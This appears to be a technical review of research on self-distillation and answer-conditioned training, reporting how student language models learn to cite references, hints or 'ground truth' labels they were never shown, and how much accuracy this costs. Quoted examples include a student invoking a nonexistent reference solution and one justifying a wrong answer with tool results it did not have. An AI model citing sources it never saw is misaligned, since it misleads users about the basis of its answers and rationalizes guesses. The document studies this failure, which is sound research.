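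Memorization does happen when problems repeat. Lu and colleagues also applied their membership test, which is designed to distinguish training records from others, to self-distillation in which the teacher sees the solution. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 512 math problems, with a frozen copy of the model as the teacher, and tested it at four points. The AUROC, for which guessing gives 0.5, rose steadily from 0.594 after 25 steps to 0.699 after 100. As a control, they replaced the student with one of their comparison models, which had trained on none of the tested records, and the AUROC stayed between 0.490 and 0.533. With the threshold set to flag only 1% of outside records by mistake, the test identified 15% of the training records at step 100.

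A student with a larger teacher, Qwen3-8B, which also had the references, left a stronger trace, at 0.726 after 25 steps and 0.877 after 100. The main math experiments with larger teachers ran for 126 steps in batches of 32, or almost eight passes through the 512 problems, which gives the student far more opportunity to memorize them than a single pass.

Here too, practice on the problems alone might explain the scores. For the main Qwen3-1.7B math student, the test scored 0.916 when the sampled traces came from a prompt that included the reference answer and 0.880 when they came from the problem alone, which suggests that much of what the test detects doesn't depend on having the reference. A more direct test would use problems with two equally good solutions, show the teacher one at random, and check whether the student later favors the solution its teacher saw.

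### A perfect teacher that transfers nothing

The student can learn to use the phrase exactly as the teacher does, but gains no information by doing so. Feng and colleagues constructed the opposite case, in which the hidden material lets the teacher answer perfectly but the student learns nothing.

The student must write a string of T zeros and ones, and a checker accepts the string only if all its digits are the same. The student picks each digit at random with equal probability, so it succeeds with probability 2^(1−T), or 1 in 512 for ten digits. The teacher's hidden material is the student's finished rollout. At every position, the teacher assigns probability 1 to the last digit of that rollout, so a string written by the teacher always passes.

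During distillation, the teacher scores the student's string. The earlier digits give no information about the last one, so the averaged teacher gives each digit a probability of one half at every position, as the student already does. The mutual information is 1 bit at every position, but the learnable shift is zero. Exact training therefore leaves the student unchanged, with a success rate that approaches zero as the string gets longer.

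The result depends on whether the teacher or the student writes the text. If the teacher wrote the strings and the student trained on them as finished traces, the student would see only strings of identical digits. It would learn to pick the first digit at random and repeat it, which would pass every time. The same hidden material can therefore be useless in on-policy distillation and ideal for fine-tuning.

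Feng and colleagues also work out that a teacher's advantage carries over only if the averaged teacher moves probability toward tokens from which the student, continuing without the hidden material, is more likely to succeed. The distillation loss doesn't measure this. Suppose the student answers correctly 80% of the time when it does its own working and 50% of the time when it cites an imaginary reference and follows it. Citing such references at the teacher's rate of 40% would lower its accuracy to 68%, even though every update had brought it closer to its target.

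### Acting on an invented citation

Once the student has written "the reference solution says No", it predicts everything that follows partly from those words. In the teacher's writing, they would be good evidence of what the reference says. Yang and colleagues derive the factor by which a token should raise or lower belief in the reference. It is the teacher's probability for that token divided by the student's. If the reference says No, the teacher gives "No" a probability of 1 and the student gives it 0.5, so the factor is 2, and belief that the reference says No rises from 50% to 100%. The same text from the student carries no information about any solution, because the student chose "No" by what amounts to a coin toss.

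How far the student then relies on the citation should depend on its training. If it is fine-tuned on finished traces, it learns from text the teacher wrote with the reference in view, so the cited answer always matches the trace's final answer. A student that learns this pattern will adopt whatever cited answer it has just made up, and in the example it would be fully confident in that answer but right half the time.

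The result of on-policy distillation is harder to predict, because the teacher scores citations that the student invented. Half of them contradict the reference in the teacher's prompt. The teacher may then favor a correction, such as "But wait, the reference solution says Yes", or it may favor text consistent with the error, as the large teacher did in the ice-cube example from Thinking Machines. If it favors a correction, the student again learns from the average. It can't tell which of its citations were wrong, so it learns to retract some at random, and each retraction cites the missing solution a second time.

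A real student can often work out the answer itself. If its calculation agrees with the reference 90% of the time, the mutual information at the content falls from 1 bit to 0.47, and its best guess at what the reference says is its own result. Such a student would mostly attribute its own answers to a solution that doesn't exist, which would be false but might do little harm. In the statistics example, however, the invented "No" contradicted the model's own calculation.

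That published excerpt is weak evidence for how common the behavior is, and it breaks off before the final answer, so it doesn't show whether the citation changed the result. To test this, a researcher could change the cited "No" to "Yes", or delete the sentence, and let the model continue from there many times. If the final answers followed the edit, the citation was influencing them.

### Feedback between student and teacher

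Once a rollout has mentioned a reference solution, another mention is more probable, particularly under a teacher whose prompt contains such a solution. An early citation could therefore raise the score of later ones in the same rollout.

The best measurements of such an effect come from ordinary on-policy distillation without hidden material, and they concern repetition rather than citations. In the *Mismatch Matters* experiments, students fell into loops, one of which repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times. On a fixed set of math problems, the share of rollouts with loops rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% after it. Yu and colleagues then took the repeating text from these rollouts, built openings that contained it different numbers of times, and measured the divergence between teacher and student on the same tokens that followed. Sixteen repetitions reduced the divergence by a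 factor of 63. When the teacher itself continued from a looping rollout, always choosing its most probable token, it continued the loop in 93% of cases.

So a teacher can come to assign high probability to text that it would not have started. But one mention of a reference solution is a much weaker cue than sixteen copies of a sentence, and nobody has run the same test with citations.

A second feedback loop can form if the teacher's weights are updated to follow the student's. Suppose that having a reference in the prompt multiplies the odds of writing the phrase by a fixed factor. A student that writes it 1% of the time has odds of 1 to 99, and a teacher that writes it 40% of the time has odds of 2 to 3, so the factor is 66. With a frozen teacher, the student climbs to 40% and stops. But if the developer then copies the student's weights into the teacher, the new teacher has odds of 2 to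 3 without the reference, and the factor of 66 raises its rate to about 98%, which becomes the student's new target. The fixed factor is a strong assumption, and a real teacher's rate might rise much less. Still, Yang and colleagues refreshed the teacher every ten steps in their main experiments, and if the run with the citation counts did the same, this loop could explain why citations kept rising.

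Yang and colleagues describe a different loop, which depends on the mutual information. They argue that as the shared weights absorb links between problems and references, the teacher becomes more sensitive to its reference, the deviation δ grows, and the weights absorb more. They present this as a proposition, but they support the increase in sensitivity only with a verbal argument and did not measure it. The loop in the example does not need that increase, because the mutual information at the phrase stays at zero throughout.

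Wang and colleagues observed such a loop, again with a different piece of text. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking by SDPO, first on math, then on science, then on tool use, with a previously correct solution as the teacher's hidden material. In one version, the teacher's weights moved 5% of the way toward the student's at every step. During the third stage, this model began to write "\boxed" over and over, and its average score across ten benchmarks fell from 55.31 to 0.05. With a frozen teacher and the same sequence of tasks, the average after the third stage was 59.00.

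The repeated token, "\boxed", came from the math and science prompts, which, unlike the tool-use prompts, ask for the final answer inside "\boxed{}". Wang and colleagues conclude that the student produced the token out of habit and that the teacher, which was derived from the student, also favored it, so the next update made it more likely. As this happened, the measured gap between teacher and student fell sharply. Leaving randomly chosen tokens out of the loss made the collapse less severe. The average after the third stage was 1.85 with a quarter of the tokens left out and 23.51 with three quarters left out. A citation habit could spread the same way, although "\boxed" spread more easily because the student had seen it in thousands of earlier prompts.

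## Training data written with the answer in view

When a developer fine-tunes a student on finished traces, all of the training text exists before training starts, so a researcher can read it, delete lines or sort it into groups, then retrain and see what changes. Lee and colleagues did this with answer-conditioned traces in July 2026.

The model that writes such a trace has the correct answer in its prompt, but the student later trains on the trace without that answer in its prompt. STaR provided the answer only for questions the model had got wrong, but some later pipelines provide it for every question. This approach is attractive because it produces data from problems that otherwise yield none. With the reference solution in its prompt, Qwen3-8B wrote four correct traces for each of the 197 hard problems that Wu and colleagues had collected.

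### How knowing the answer changes the reasoning

It isn't obvious that showing the answer should do any harm. The correctness filter also selects traces by their final answer, and filtered answer-blind traces are good training data. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20 of 100 attempts, and 15 of the 20 successes include a false start. Let Q be the problem and R a trace that ends in the correct answer a. After filtering, the probability of drawing R is:

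P(R | Q, a) = P(R | Q) / P(a | Q)

Here P(a | Q), the model's overall chance of reaching the answer, is 0.2. The filter multiplies the probability of every correct trace by 5, so three quarters of the surviving traces still contain a false start. If putting the answer in the prompt had the same effect, it would produce the same mixture without the 80 discarded attempts.

A language model that is given an answer and asked to justify it continues the text rather than using the prompt to filter its own attempts. Such text usually continues with something like a textbook solution, whose author knew the result and left out the dead ends. Perhaps only one trace in ten would then contain a false start. A student model trained on these traces gets little practice at recovering from false starts, which it will need to do when it isn't given the answer.

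The lexical and probabilistic anchoring scores described earlier come from Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. Their third score, trajectory anchoring, compares how uncertain a model is about the next token with and without the answer in its prompt. They measure uncertainty by entropy, H, which is zero when one token is certain and rises as the probabilities spread out:

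trajectory anchoring = average of [ H(next token | Q, trace so far) − H(next token | Q, A, trace so far) ]

In the derivative problem, a model that gives "+" and "=" a probability of 0.5 each has an entropy of 1 bit. If adding the answer to the prompt changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, so this position contributes 0.53 bits to the average.

Peng and colleagues took questions that people had asked chatbots, paired each with a polished response from a larger model, and had Qwen3-4B-Thinking write reasoning that led to the response. The average gap, measured at five points in each trace, was 0.32 for these traces and 0.02 for traces written from the question alone. Part of the difference may be harmless, since a chat question has many acceptable responses and a trace written from the question alone may lead to a different one. The comparison is cleaner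 in mathematics, where both kinds of trace can end at the same answer.

### The same problems under two prompts

Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write two traces per problem under each of two prompts. One prompt contained only the problem, while the other added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept the first correct trace from each prompt and used only the 935 problems for which both prompts produced a correct trace. They then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B with identical settings, one on each set of traces. The two training sets had the same problems and final answers, and neither included the answer in the student's prompt. Each run was short, with a single pass in batches of 48, or about 20 updates.

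The table gives the average of three training runs for each student. The two programming rows come from a separate pair of students, trained on code.

| Test | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Minerva (graduate-level science and math) | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (olympiad-level math) | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |
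| MBPP+ (programming) | 68.3 | 58.8 | 9.5 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 72.8 | 63.6 | 9.2 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 54.8 | 54.0 | 0.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science) | 37.6 | 40.2 | −2.6 |

Qwen3-8B scored 95.2 on MATH-500 before this training. Training on its own answer-blind traces left that score unchanged, while training on the answer-conditioned ones lowered it by 16.2 points. Repeat runs gave similar results, with scores between 94.6 and 95.4 for answer-blind traces and between 78.0 and 79.6 for answer-conditioned ones. The loss mostly grew with difficulty, from none on the easiest of MATH-500's five levels to 21.4 points on the fourth. AIME contributes only 60 problems, but all three answer-conditioned runs lost between 26.7 and 28.3 points there.

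The answer-conditioned student lost some of its accuracy by leaving problems unfinished. It failed to produce a final answer within 32,768 tokens on 7.4% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for the answer-blind student. On the problems both students finished, it was still 9.5 points less accurate. Qwen3-8B could already derive the answers to 95% of these problems, so about twenty updates must have disrupted an existing ability. Lee and colleagues instead write that the student never learned to derive an unknown answer.

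The length of the traces doesn't explain the loss. The answer-conditioned trace was shorter for 732 of the 935 problems, and the average difference was about 5,800 characters. To test whether this mattered, Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind trace to the length of its counterpart, kept the correct final answer, and trained another student on the result. That student scored 95.0. The answer-conditioned student had trained on shorter traces but wrote outputs about 29% longer than the answer-blind student's.

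### Traces that state the answer early

An answer-conditioned trace often gives its answer near the beginning. Lee and colleagues measure this with the answer-first rate, the share of traces that state the final answer within the first 20% of their characters. The rate was 47.4% for the answer-conditioned traces and 26.6% for the answer-blind ones. An answer-blind trace can count as answer-first because the model guessed well, or perhaps because a short answer such as 2 appeared in the working by coincidence.

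To test whether the early answers were connected with the harm, they split the answer-conditioned traces into 438 that stated the answer early and 497 that did not, and trained a student on each group. The first student scored 64.2 on MATH-500 and the second 86.2. In two repeats, the gap was 13.2 and 18.0 points. Because the two groups contain different problems, they also trained students on the answer-blind traces for each group. Those students scored 94.0 and 94.8, so the choice of problems explains almost none of the gap.

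They then deleted from each of the 438 early traces the single line where the correct answer first appeared. That line was typically 302 characters long, about 1.4% of the trace. A student trained on the shortened traces scored 88.8, higher than the 86.2 from the traces that stated the answer late. Lee and colleagues compare this with the 64.2 from the uncut traces and conclude that the line accounts for 83% of the damage. However, 64.2 was the lowest of three runs, and against the average of 67.3 the gain is about 21 points instead of 25.

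Stating the answer early doesn't seem to be harmful in itself. Of the answer-blind traces for those same 438 problems, 48.9% also stated the answer early, and the student trained on them scored 94.0. The difference may lie in where the teacher got the answer. In an answer-blind trace, the teacher has to get it from the problem, by a guess or a quick calculation that the rest of the trace can check. When writing an answer-conditioned trace, the teacher can take the answer from its prompt, and the student then trains on a step that nothing in its own input supports.

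Some of the deleted lines may have openly cited a supplied answer. A line such as "the answer is supposed to be 14" states the answer early and also implies that somebody supplied it. Lee and colleagues did not count such lines, so their deletion experiment can't separate the effect of early answers from the effect of citations.

The students picked up some of the habit. On MATH-500, where neither student was given the answer, the answer-first rate was 48.7% for the answer-conditioned student, 36.5% for the answer-blind student and 38.7% for the original model. This rate is based on the student's own final answer, right or wrong. On the 387 problems that all three models solved, the gap between the two students was 9.4 points. Much of that gap reflects longer outputs, since the first 20% of a longer output covers more text. When the rate is measured over a fixed number of characters instead,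 the gap on problems of matched difficulty shrinks to between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

The answer-conditioned student stated its answer early in 74.2% of its 62 incorrect outputs, compared with 44.7% of its correct ones. That would fit a student that guesses an answer and then produces reasoning to support it, although the student may also simply guess more on harder problems.

### Asking for a justification or a derivation

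The answer-conditioned prompt contained both the answer and a request to reach it. To separate their effects, Lee and colleagues kept the answer in the prompt and changed the request. When they told the model to derive the result from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end, the loss on MATH-500 fell from 16.2 points to 4.3, and the answer-first rate fell from 47.4% to 36.0%. Two more neutral requests, which they label "final-check" and "out-of-band", reduced the loss to 1.3 and 0.7 points.

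The last two figures may be slightly too low. Those students were trained with a different memory-saving method, and an answer-blind student trained the same way scored 96.2 in its one run. Against that score, the losses would be 2.5 and 1.9 points. Even so, most of the harm comes from asking the model to justify the answer, since showing it the answer has little effect by itself. This agrees with the argument about filtering, because if the model still reasons through the problem, its correct traces should resemble those a filter would have kept.

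Asking the model to hide the answer is less effective. Peng and colleagues told the model three times in the prompt that its reasoning must not reveal or hint at the solution. In a stronger version, they added that any leak would be "severely punished by the Almighty Ruler". Both prompts slightly reduced the overlap in wording between trace and answer, but trajectory anchoring rose from 0.32 to 0.35. They compare the rise to the psychological finding that people told not to think of a white bear think of it more. They have not tested that explanation inside the model, and the rise was much smaller when they repeated the measurement with Qwen3-8B.

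Lee and colleagues' most successful requests may work better than a ban because they change what the model does, whereas a ban mainly changes what it is allowed to write. The comparison is loose because one team used math problems with short answers and the other used chat questions whose answers were whole responses.

Peng and colleagues also trained students on 100,000 traces of this kind, with a much larger Qwen3 model as the teacher. Qwen3-8B fell from 70.0 to 33.3 on AIME 2025 after training on traces from the ordinary prompt, and scored 35.0 and 33.3 with the two prompts that hid the answer. These results are weaker evidence about answer-conditioning than Lee and colleagues', even though they look worse. The AIME comparison has no student trained on answer-blind traces, and the training data contained little mathematics of that level, which Peng and colleagues say contributed to the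 drop. In a smaller experiment on chat questions, the scores were 45.2 with answer-blind traces and 44.0 with answer-conditioned ones.

### Code, multiple choice and other models

For programming problems, the prompt included the reference solution instead of the answer. Lee and colleagues started with 474 training problems from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and kept 379 that Qwen3-8B solved both with and without the reference in its prompt. With the reference, 92.1% of the traces contained a word-for-word fragment of it, and 13.0% contained one in the first fifth of the reasoning. Without it, the figures were 12.2% and 1.3%. Some matches occur without the reference because two programs for a simple exercise often share a line.

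The loss on MBPP+ was 11.9, 5.3 and 11.3 points in the three runs, so its size is less certain than in mathematics. The HumanEval+ result is weaker still, at 1.6 standard errors from zero. Cutting the answer-blind traces to matching lengths again made no difference, with scores of 70.7 for the cut traces and 70.8 for the full ones in the two runs compared.

Lee and colleagues found no reliable loss on the two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. They say this is because such tests require choosing between options, with little derivation. That is plausible for MMLU, but many GPQA questions require several steps of calculation. Another explanation is that the models had little opportunity to reason in these tests. Lee and colleagues report a GPQA-Diamond score of 41.9 for the untrained Qwen3-8B, whereas Peng and colleagues report 58.1 for the same model in its thinking mode, and a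 fall to 49.5 after training on answer-conditioned traces. If Lee and colleagues' students wrote short answers or none of their usual reasoning, the tests would not have revealed damage to long reasoning.

They repeated the MATH-500 comparison with seven other reasoning models, each trained on its own traces. The table's second column shows how much the answer-first rate of each model's traces rose when the prompt contained the answer. Six of the eight rows come from single training runs.

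| Model | Rise in answer-first rate | Answer-blind score | Answer-conditioned score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 65.8 | 64.6 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 92.2 | 83.4 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 89.7 | 82.4 | 7.3 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 94.8 | 82.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 92.2 | 74.6 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
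| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 89.6 | 59.8 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 94.0 | 64.8 | 29.2 |

The rise and the loss have a correlation of 0.96 across the eight models, but with so few models the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 0.99. Lee and colleagues also used the relationship to predict the loss for four of the models before testing them, which is better evidence. They predicted 17.4 points for Llama-Nemotron-8B and observed 17.6. Their largest miss was for Qwen3-1.7B, where they predicted 24.4 and observed 29.8.

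They left out a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, which had the largest rise, at 45.5 points. Both of its students fell below 5% accuracy, including the one trained on answer-blind traces, so comparing them would be meaningless. But the omission leaves the relationship untested for models that respond most strongly to seeing the answer.

The losses in the table are relative to answer-blind training, not to the model's score before training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started at 79.6, so even training on its answer-conditioned traces improved it, though less than training on the answer-blind ones. This may be part of why rationalization helped in STaR, where the model was far weaker and had much more to gain.

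The damage also occurs when the teacher and student are different models. Qwen3-8B scored 14.8 points lower when trained on answer-conditioned traces from Llama-Nemotron-8B than when trained on answer-blind ones, and 10.2 points lower with traces from GLM-Z1-9B. For the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, trained on Qwen3-8B's traces, the average loss was 6.9 points, but the losses in the three runs were 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0.

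Lee and colleagues also tested STaR's more sparing approach, which uses the answer only for problems the model failed to solve. They combined answer-conditioned traces for those problems with answer-blind traces for the solved ones, and 45.8% of the resulting training set was answer-conditioned. Qwen3-8B scored 91.2 when trained on this mixture and 95.2 when trained on the answer-blind traces alone, so leaving out the failed problems worked better.

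### Open citations in the training traces

None of these experiments shows how often answer-conditioning produces spurious references. Lee and colleagues found evidence of anchoring by measuring early answers and accuracy, but they did not count open citations in the training traces or the students' outputs.

Wu and colleagues counted citations in training traces using their list of phrases such as "reference solution". They compared four earlier ways of constructing traces from a reference solution. Qwen3-8B wrote 588 traces with each method, covering 147 hard math problems. Traces written with the solution in the prompt averaged 26.35 matches each. The other three methods are meant to make traces easier for a student to learn from, and they adjust the choice of tokens to bring the text closer to what the student would write. Two of them produced more matches than the plain prompt, with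 DAIL averaging 31.46 and Hinted Decode 39.26, while DASD averaged 22.44. Wu and colleagues' own decoding method averaged 0.015.

All of these traces except the ones from DASD had passed a correctness check. The DASD outputs had fallen into repetition and never finished, so Wu and colleagues picked them at random. Some of the DASD matches may be one phrase repeated many times. More generally, an average of 26 matches doesn't show what share of traces cite the solution, because a few traces with hundreds of matches could produce that average.

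Wu and colleagues also gave the model full solutions to problems it couldn't solve, whereas Lee and colleagues gave only the final answers to problems it could solve unaided. Lee and colleagues' traces may therefore contain far fewer citations.

Most of the published evidence consists of counts, but Peng and colleagues quote a trace. A user had asked why teenage girls become fixated on the private lives of women footballers, then asked about "shipping", the habit of imagining two people as a couple. The model was given a finished response and asked to write the reasoning behind it. It planned to "Identify Key Themes from the Provided Response" and ended by saying that its thinking matched the response's structure and content. This accurately describes what the model was given, but a student trained on the trace sees only the conversation, which includes no provided response. Wu and colleagues'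 search would have missed the phrase "provided response" because it isn't on their list.

All of this describes the students' training text. Wu and colleagues trained students on their traces and measured accuracy, but did not report how often those students cited a hint or a solution.

### Open citations by a trained student

*Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) includes a count of spurious references for a fine-tuned student. The researchers gave the teacher, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 18,388 patient histories from published case reports, each with the confirmed diagnosis. They instructed it to save any explicit use of the diagnosis for the end of its reasoning. One history describes an 18-year-old with mild facial weakness, tired leg muscles and a slightly raised level of a muscle enzyme. The teacher discussed these signs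 and then wrote "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy", using the machine learning term for the correct label in a dataset.

Singh and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct on these traces, with only the patient history in its prompt, and tested it on 2,000 other cases. In 678 of them (33.9%), the student named a specific disease as the ground truth. That disease was wrong in 604 of the 678 cases, and in 74.5% of those 604 the student also gave it as its diagnosis. One would expect this if the student had learned from traces in which the cited label always matched the diagnosis.

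The figure of 33.9% comes from one training run and one small, weak model. It is also a minimum, because the search covered only variants of "ground truth is". Singh and colleagues don't give the share of training traces that contained the phrase, so their result can't be used to test the averaging argument's prediction that the student would cite a label as often as its teacher did.

They then used an automatic search to delete the phrase and its accompanying label from the same traces, and trained a second student on the edited traces. This student wrote the phrase in only 3 of the 2,000 cases. Its accuracy was 19.6%, compared with 17.2% for the first student and 15.5% for the teacher without the diagnosis.

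Singh and colleagues emphasize a larger contrast within the first student's results. It was right in 20.5% of the cases where it didn't write the phrase, and in fewer than 3% of those where the phrase named the wrong disease. But the second group includes only cases where the student had already named the wrong disease, so a low score was almost guaranteed. It is fairer to compare the two students on all 678 cases with the phrase, whether the disease named was right or wrong. The published figures imply that the first student was right in 10.8% of these and the second in 14.9%. These cases were harder than average for both students, and deleting the phrase from the training data was associated with a gain of about four percentage points on them.

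The first student also corrected itself more often, 0.83 times per response versus 0.15 for the second. Singh and colleagues suggest that the extra corrections came from the student disputing the label it had invented, as in "wait—the ground truth says X, but...".

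## How often self-distilled models cite material they cannot see

A self-distilled student learns to cite material it cannot see, even though the teacher writes no traces from which it could copy phrases like "the ground truth is". By the end of one training run, more than half of the student's rollouts contained the word "hint", although none of its prompts had included a hint.

### One word over five epochs

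Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) published the counts for that run and seven others in *ViCuR*. They trained Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-8B, which take images as well as text, on visual reasoning problems with a lot of geometry. In the self-distillation runs, the teacher was the same model with a hint in its prompt, labeled "[Hint]". Their example hint, for a problem about two chords that cross inside a circle, gives the intersecting chords theorem and the equation x · 8 = 4 · 6. The student received only the diagram and the question.

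At each step the student wrote one rollout for each of 128 problems. Tian and colleagues searched the rollouts for the word "hint", in upper or lower case. The number of rollouts containing it rose from 107 in the first epoch to 4,054 in the fifth for the 2B student, and from 38 to 3,743 for the 8B student. They give only counts, so the table divides each count by the 7,040 rollouts in an epoch (55 steps of 128 rollouts). A "visual cue" is a hint that only describes the relevant parts of the image.

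| Student | Teacher | Hint in the teacher's prompt | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Same model | Reasoning hint | 1.5% | 10.6% | 42.9% | 54.6% | 57.6% |
| 8B | Same model | Reasoning hint | 0.5% | 2.6% | 34.8% | 51.5% | 53.2% |
| 2B | Same model | Visual cue | 1.3% | 3.5% | 17.0% | 39.2% | 46.4% |
| 8B | Same model | Visual cue | 0.4% | 0.6% | 1.5% | 16.0% | 34.4% |
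| 2B | 8B | None | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 8B | 32B | None | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2B | 8B | Visual cue | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 8B | 32B | Visual cue | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

The runs with a larger teacher and no hint show roughly how often the word turns up for other reasons. In the fifth epoch it appeared in 39 of the 2B student's rollouts and 16 of the 8B student's. Ordinary uses of "hint" therefore can't account for thousands of matches. (The control isn't perfect, because these runs differ from the self-distillation runs in the size of the teacher as well as in the missing hint.)

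The early growth was close to exponential. With the no-hint counts subtracted as background, the 8B student's count rose from 12 to 161 to 2,433 over the first three epochs, increases of 13-fold and then 15-fold. The 2B student's count also grew 15-fold, from 46 to 691, before it slowed. These factors are rough because the starting counts are small. Still, one would expect this pattern when training scores only the tokens the student wrote, as Tian and colleagues' training did, because the more mentions the student writes, the more of them training can reward.

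The counts then leveled off, as expected from the averaging argument once the student cites as often as its teacher. Tian and colleagues don't report the teacher's rate, which is needed to test that prediction.

Rollouts that mentioned a hint also mentioned it more often as training went on. In the first epoch, they contained the word "hint" 1.1 times on average. By the fifth, the average was 9.4 for the 2B student and 11.9 for the 8B student, in outputs of at most 4,096 tokens. One mention may make the next more likely, consistent with the feedback argument. Some of these rollouts may also repeat a single sentence until they reach the length limit, in which case part of the 50 to 60% consists of broken outputs rather than reasoning that relies on an imaginary hint.

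Tian and colleagues argue that a visual cue adds little to what the student can get from the image, so on the mutual-information account little should leak. Citations started later with cues, but they still reached 46.4% and 34.4% and were rising when training ended. Both kinds of hint carried the same "[Hint]" label, which a student that imitates its teacher's wording would pick up in either case, so these runs support imitation as the source of the stock phrase. The cue runs also added a small module to help the student find the relevant parts of the image, so the cues may not explain all of the delay.

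The choice of teacher made a larger difference than the kind of hint. With visual cues in the teacher's prompt, the 2B student mentioned a hint in 46.4% of its fifth-epoch rollouts when it was its own teacher, and in 3.5% when the teacher was the 8B model. For the 8B student, the figures were 34.4% and 0.6%. Larger models may be better at using a hint without mentioning it, but the published counts can't confirm this. No run combined a larger teacher with reasoning hints.

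These counts all come from training rollouts, and Tian and colleagues did not search the student's answers to test problems. By the fifth epoch, the student had already practiced on the same training problems four times. Its prompt contained no hint during training, just as it would contain none in use, so the counts are still relevant to how it would behave in use. They are probably too low, because a search for "hint" misses phrases such as "the reference solution says".

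### Citations under three versions of the loss

Yang and colleagues reported in April 2026 that their model cited solutions it had not been given more and more often throughout 100 steps of self-distillation from a teacher that saw the solutions. Validation accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined, so the model briefly improved at the problems even as these citations increased.

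They published curves but didn't specify, in the passage presenting them, which phrases they counted as citations or how many outputs they searched. The curves therefore show a trend, but not a rate comparable to Tian and colleagues' percentages.

Citations rose under all three versions of the loss tested. They rose most when the target was the teacher's single most probable token and least when it was the student's. Accuracy fell faster in the versions with more citations.

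The version with the most citations can teach the student to start a citation only at positions where a citation is the teacher's most likely continuation. The teacher, which had the solution in its prompt, must therefore have been more likely to cite it than to continue with ordinary working at a fair number of positions.

Yang and colleagues predicted that citations would rise under every version, because the solution influences the direction of the update in each one. They did, but the plot includes no run in which the teacher lacked a solution, so it doesn't show that citations would otherwise have stayed flat. Tian and colleagues' runs with a larger teacher and no hint are better evidence for that.

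Yang and colleagues saw a clear rise in spurious references within 100 steps, whereas Tian and colleagues' 8B student was only at 2.6% in the epoch that ended at step 110. This may be partly because the steps differed in size. For their main experiments, Yang and colleagues list a learning rate ten times as high, batches of 256 problems instead of 128, and eight rollouts per problem instead of one. If the run with the citation counts used those settings, its 100 steps involved far more training than Tian and colleagues' first 100. Yang and colleagues' full-vocabulary loss can also make spurious references more likely before one appears by chance in a rollout.

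### A student that did not pick up the habit

Penaloza and colleagues reported a contrary result in February 2026. In their main method, π-Distill, one model serves as both teacher and student, and the teacher version writes the text. The teacher version completes customer-service tasks, such as canceling or returning an order, and its prompt includes information from a stronger model's successful attempt. The method rewards the teacher version for completing the task, trains the student version on the teacher's text, or does both.

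A conversation counted as leaking if any message in it contained one of ten terms, including "secret", "privileged", "hint" and "correct tool calls". The share of leaking conversations rose during training for all three kinds of hidden material, even though the prompt placed the material under the heading "Secret information" and told the model never to mention it. One version of the prompt added that the model would be penalized for mentioning it.

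That increase concerns the teacher, whose prompt contained the material, so its citations were accurate. A separate test checked for spurious references by running Qwen3-8B without the hidden material at intervals over 300 training steps. The share of conversations containing the listed terms did not meaningfully increase.

In their final experiments, Penaloza and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each listed term the model wrote. They don't say in their appendix whether the model in the student test had been trained with this penalty. When they compared teachers trained with and without it, the penalty slightly lowered the share of leaking conversations and made no noticeable difference to task performance. The penalty alone is therefore unlikely to explain the flat result for the student, but nobody has tested its effect on the student.

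Of the three kinds of hidden material, leakage was highest when the prompt listed only the names of the tools the stronger model had used. It was lower when the prompt also included the arguments. If leakage depended mainly on how much information the hidden material contains, the fuller record should have produced more leakage.

Telling a model not to mention hints can itself lead the model to mention them. Penaloza and colleagues show a trace from an early travel-planning experiment in which Qwen3-4B writes, "Avoid mentioning hints, just present the plan logically." They don't include the full prompt, so it isn't clear whether the model had been given any hints. A student trained on such a trace could learn to write similar reminders, which refer to hints.

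### The highest published rate

In *SpatialOPSD*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the highest rate of the four studies, but they also use the loosest measure. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on questions about space and viewpoint. A typical question shows two photographs of the same scene and asks which way the camera moved between them. To produce the hidden material, they had an agent answer the questions by writing Python code and calling tools for tasks such as 3D reconstruction. They kept the 5,008 correct attempts and had Qwen3.5-9B summarize each one.

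The teacher's prompt contained the summary, and the student's had only the images and the question. The text around the summary described it as an execution trace from a "vision-tool-augmented agent" and included an instruction not to copy or cite it. After 156 steps of ordinary self-distillation, 82.7% of the student's responses to evaluation questions contained at least one of the words "agent", "trace" and "tool". In one example, the student justified a wrong answer by describing results from tools it didn't have.

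These are common words, and the search counts "trace the path" as a leak. Li and colleagues also list "trace" elsewhere as a sign that the model is tracking the camera's movement. They don't report how often the untrained model used the three words, so we don't know how much training increased their use.

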